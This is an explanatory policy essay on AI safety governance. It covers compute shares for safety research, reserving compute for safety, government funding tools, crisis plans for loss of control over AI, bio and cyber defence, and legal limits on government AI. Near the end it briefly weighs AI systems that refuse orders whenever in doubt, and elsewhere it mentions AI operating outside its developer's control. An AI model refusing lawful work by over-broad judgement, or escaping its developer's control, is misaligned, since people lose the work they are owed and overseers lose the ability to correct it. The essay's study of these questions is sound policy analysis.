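Anthropic is the only leading company known to have published how much of its research computing power goes to safety. The share was about 6% in the week of 13 to 20 July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). AI-driven research and development took about 12%.

The 6% is a share of research computing power, while the AI Futures Project's proposed minimum of 25% for safety is a share of all the company's computing power, including the chips that serve customers. If research used two-thirds of Anthropic's computing power, the 6% would be 4% of the total.

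The figure is also a poor measure of how much effort Anthropic puts into safety. Some safety research needs careful thought but few chips, so safety could take up a much larger share of the staff's time than of the company's computing power. The week measured may also be unrepresentative. If a company doubled its research computing power to start a large training run, safety's share would fall from 6% to 3% without anyone doing less safety work. Anthropic says it would expect its figures to shift if companies coordinated on pacing. The share is probably most useful for following one company over several years, if its definition of safety work stays the same.

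OpenAI has not published a comparable measurement, but in July 2023 it promised to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to a new team working on the alignment of superintelligence. It disbanded the team less than a year later, and Fortune reported in May 2024 that the team had never received that much. A pledge like this is of little use unless someone outside the company can check it.

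Without such data, outsiders have counted publications. *How Much of AI Labs’ Research Is Safety?* uses an AI model to sort the titles of research posts and papers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind up to 2025. Safety made up a falling share of Anthropic's publications. The company's priorities may have changed, or it may only have started to publish more about its products. Companies also keep their most valuable capabilities research secret, so safety probably makes up a larger share of their publications than of their research.

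### Reserving a share for safety

A government could require AI companies to use a minimum share of their computing power for safety. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose taking the extra computing power from capabilities research. In their example, that research falls from 66% of a company's computing power to 20%. Another 51% goes to serving customers, and the remaining 29% goes to all other uses.

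In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, the economist Li Gan (2026) models a company that divides its chips among capabilities research, safety research and customers. If the company expands safety research using chips that serve customers, customers get less service now, but new capabilities arrive on the same dates. If it uses chips from capabilities research, new capabilities arrive later, which gives safety researchers more time to prepare but makes customers wait longer for better AI. So the more customers stand to gain from the finished technology, the stronger the case for taking the chips from customers rather than from capabilities research.

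In Gan's main example, the risk of catastrophe is 75% if development continues at full speed. Taking computing power from customers, mostly early on, reduces the risk to 51%. The same policy lowers a full-speed risk of 25% to 14%. The best rule Gan tested, which also cuts capabilities research, is about equal or less than one percentage point better.

If this is right, governments could reduce the risk a lot without slowing AI down. But the model assumes a particular relationship between computing power for safety and the risk of catastrophe, which nobody has measured. If safety research is mainly short of good ideas or tests, more chips will achieve much less. A 51% risk of catastrophe is also far too high to treat the problem as solved.

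A rule could instead reserve a share of AI labour, the work that AI systems do in research. At Anthropic's July level, reserving a quarter of the computing power used for AI-driven research would take up only 3% of all its research computing power. If AI-driven research later grew to 60% of research computing power, that share would rise to 15%. A company could therefore accept the rule now while giving up little computing power, and it would have to reserve more as automation advanced.

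Any such rule has to define safety research, and much of this research also makes AI more capable. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's judgements of their answers, came partly from work on alignment and later helped make chatbots commercially successful. Weak-to-strong supervision could do the same, since a company that no longer needed expert labels could train powerful models more cheaply. In Gan's model, committing to a fixed share before anyone knows how well safety research works does little harm, except when safety research also advances capabilities.

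Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, accept that nobody can draw an exact line between capabilities and safety research. They would rather count some harmless work as capabilities research than let companies relabel capabilities research as safety. They would also ignore work that uses very little computing power. This is a reasonable approach for a cap on capabilities research, but it would give companies less reason to do useful safety work that counted as capabilities research.

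Safety research that also speeds up AI can still be worth doing if it reduces risk enough to compensate. For example, a project that made a model's reasoning easier to check might be well worth doing even if it also helped the company find bugs. The overlap is a much stronger objection to projects that mainly make models more obedient and useful, which companies have commercial reasons to fund anyway.

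### Paying for protective technology

Chan and colleagues suggest that governments support safety research and beneficial applications if companies' existing incentives fall short. Besides grants, the familiar method, the report lists tax incentives, prizes, commitments to buy a product and allocations of computing power. Each method requires officials to know something different in advance.

| Tool | What the government does | What officials need to know |
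|---|---|---|
| Grant | Pays for research before there are results | Which researchers or ideas are promising |
| Tax incentive | Makes one kind of research cheaper | How to define that kind of research |
| Prize | Pays whoever achieves a stated result | How to recognise success |
| Purchase commitment | Promises to buy a product if someone makes it | What the product must do, and what it is worth |
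| Computing power | Lends chips to chosen researchers | Who could make good use of them |

Officials who offer a prize or a purchase commitment choose the problem but leave the technology open, and they pay nothing if nobody solves it. This helps answer critics of this kind of policy, who object that officials are bad at picking technologies. The critics have a point, because even specialists failed to foresee important changes in AI, such as the arrival of reasoning models.

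Governments have used both. In 2009, donors committed $1.5 billion to buy pneumococcal vaccines for poor countries. Companies had already done much of the scientific work, so the commitment is better evidence that guaranteed demand gets a product made and delivered than that it leads to inventions. DARPA, the American defence research agency, ran a competition for AI systems that find and repair software flaws, and awarded the winning team $4 million in August 2025.

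These tools work less well for alignment, because judges would often have no reliable way to recognise success. Grants and computing power suit such work better. In July 2025, for example, Britain's AI Security Institute started a £15 million alignment research programme that offers both. Some of the projects officials fund will fail, so it makes sense to back several approaches.

Some purchases are worth making whichever forecast is right. Secure software and faster vaccine production would be valuable even if AI progress stalled.

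### Plans and exercises

William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that AI could compress a century of technological progress into a decade, bringing new weapons, new ways to seize power and disputes over the rights of digital minds. People can leave some of these problems until later, when more capable AI might be able to help, but they need to prepare now for those that arrive before then or where the chance to act closes early. For instance, it is much easier to agree on limits to power before anyone knows who will have it.

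Governments can start with emergency plans, which cost little. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) point out that defence planners prepare for an attack on Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is. They want governments to prepare for rapid AI progress in the same way, and to decide in advance which events should make officials reconsider their plans. Their examples include AI independently completing software projects that last several weeks and AI substantially automating more than 50% of AI research.

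Those triggers may be reached soon. Anthropic rated 26% of its research in August as led by AI, though that measure may not match RAND's. Sarma and colleagues also warn that if the shortest forecasts are right, governments will have to do much of this preparation in far less time, or it will come too late.

They suggest different timing for different policies. Spending on innovation should continue whatever officials believe about timelines, while help for workers can respond to changes in the labour market. Security measures should depend on what AI can do and whether it gives attackers an advantage. The advice on workers is the most doubtful in a fast transition, because employment figures arrive late and retraining programmes take time to set up.

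Chan and colleagues recommend separate plans for large effects on employment, for international instability and for a loss of control over AI. This is sensible because different people would have to respond in the first hours of each. A labour ministry can prepare support for people who lose their jobs, but it can't help much if an AI system is operating outside its developer's control. A plan for loss of control would at least have to specify who is in charge, how officials can reach the company at night and what they can legally order.

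An exercise can show whether a plan works by having participants play governments and companies and decide how to respond to news of an unfolding crisis. Chan and his co-authors cite examples from outside government: the AI Futures Project's tabletop exercise, a RAND exercise on a surprise in cyberspace, and Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game about the development of AI. Such games can reveal practical faults, such as two agencies that each expect the other to act, but only if the participants include the officials who would make the real decisions. The games are poor evidence about what will happen, because their designers choose the events.

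Institutions also need to work faster, and Chan et al. suggest using AI in policy work to save time. AI could summarise evidence or compare drafts quite safely, but officials who relied on it to choose a policy would face the same difficulty as the safety researchers, because there is no clear measure of how good a policy is.

### Defences against biological and cyber attack

Defences against disease need the longest preparation because so much of the work is physical. Factories, trained staff and stocks of protective equipment have to be in place before an outbreak. Chan and colleagues recommend funding better medical countermeasures, such as treatments and vaccines, against biological threats that AI makes possible. Measures that work against many diseases, such as good masks and cleaner indoor air, can be prepared without predicting which disease will come.

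AI has already helped cyber defenders find many weaknesses. Under Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave selected organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview so that they could secure their software. Anthropic says the model found more than ten thousand serious flaws in the first weeks, and that the bottleneck had moved from finding flaws to fixing them.

Defenders got the tool before most attackers could, which is differential development in practice. But the advantage lasts only until attackers get a similar model, and a flaw that someone has found but not fixed is still dangerous. Hospitals and small local governments often run old software and have few people to update it. Public money would probably do more good helping them update it than finding more flaws.

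### Limits on how governments use AI

Governments also need limits on their own use of AI. Today a leader who wants to break the law needs many people to cooperate, and soldiers or civil servants can refuse. If AI systems did that work and obeyed every order, this check would disappear. Chan and colleagues suggest requiring governments' AI systems to follow the law, which would include refusing illegal orders.

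Such a rule is hard to apply because people disagree about what the law requires, and courts can take years to decide. A system that refused whenever it had doubts could obstruct an elected government, but it would provide no protection if it accepted any legal argument from its superiors. The rule would work best in clear cases, such as an order to ignore a court's judgment or falsify an election result.

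Governments could also publish the instructions that tell their AI systems how to behave. OpenAI and Anthropic already publish such documents for their commercial models, so this is feasible, although a government would want to keep some military details secret. Chan et al. also propose giving legislatures and courts their own AI tools, so that they can keep up with an executive that uses AI, and giving citizens timely access to systems that could help them detect and challenge unlawful uses. A legislature could arrange most of this through ordinary budgets and purchasing rules, and would find it easier to do so before the executive comes to depend on AI.
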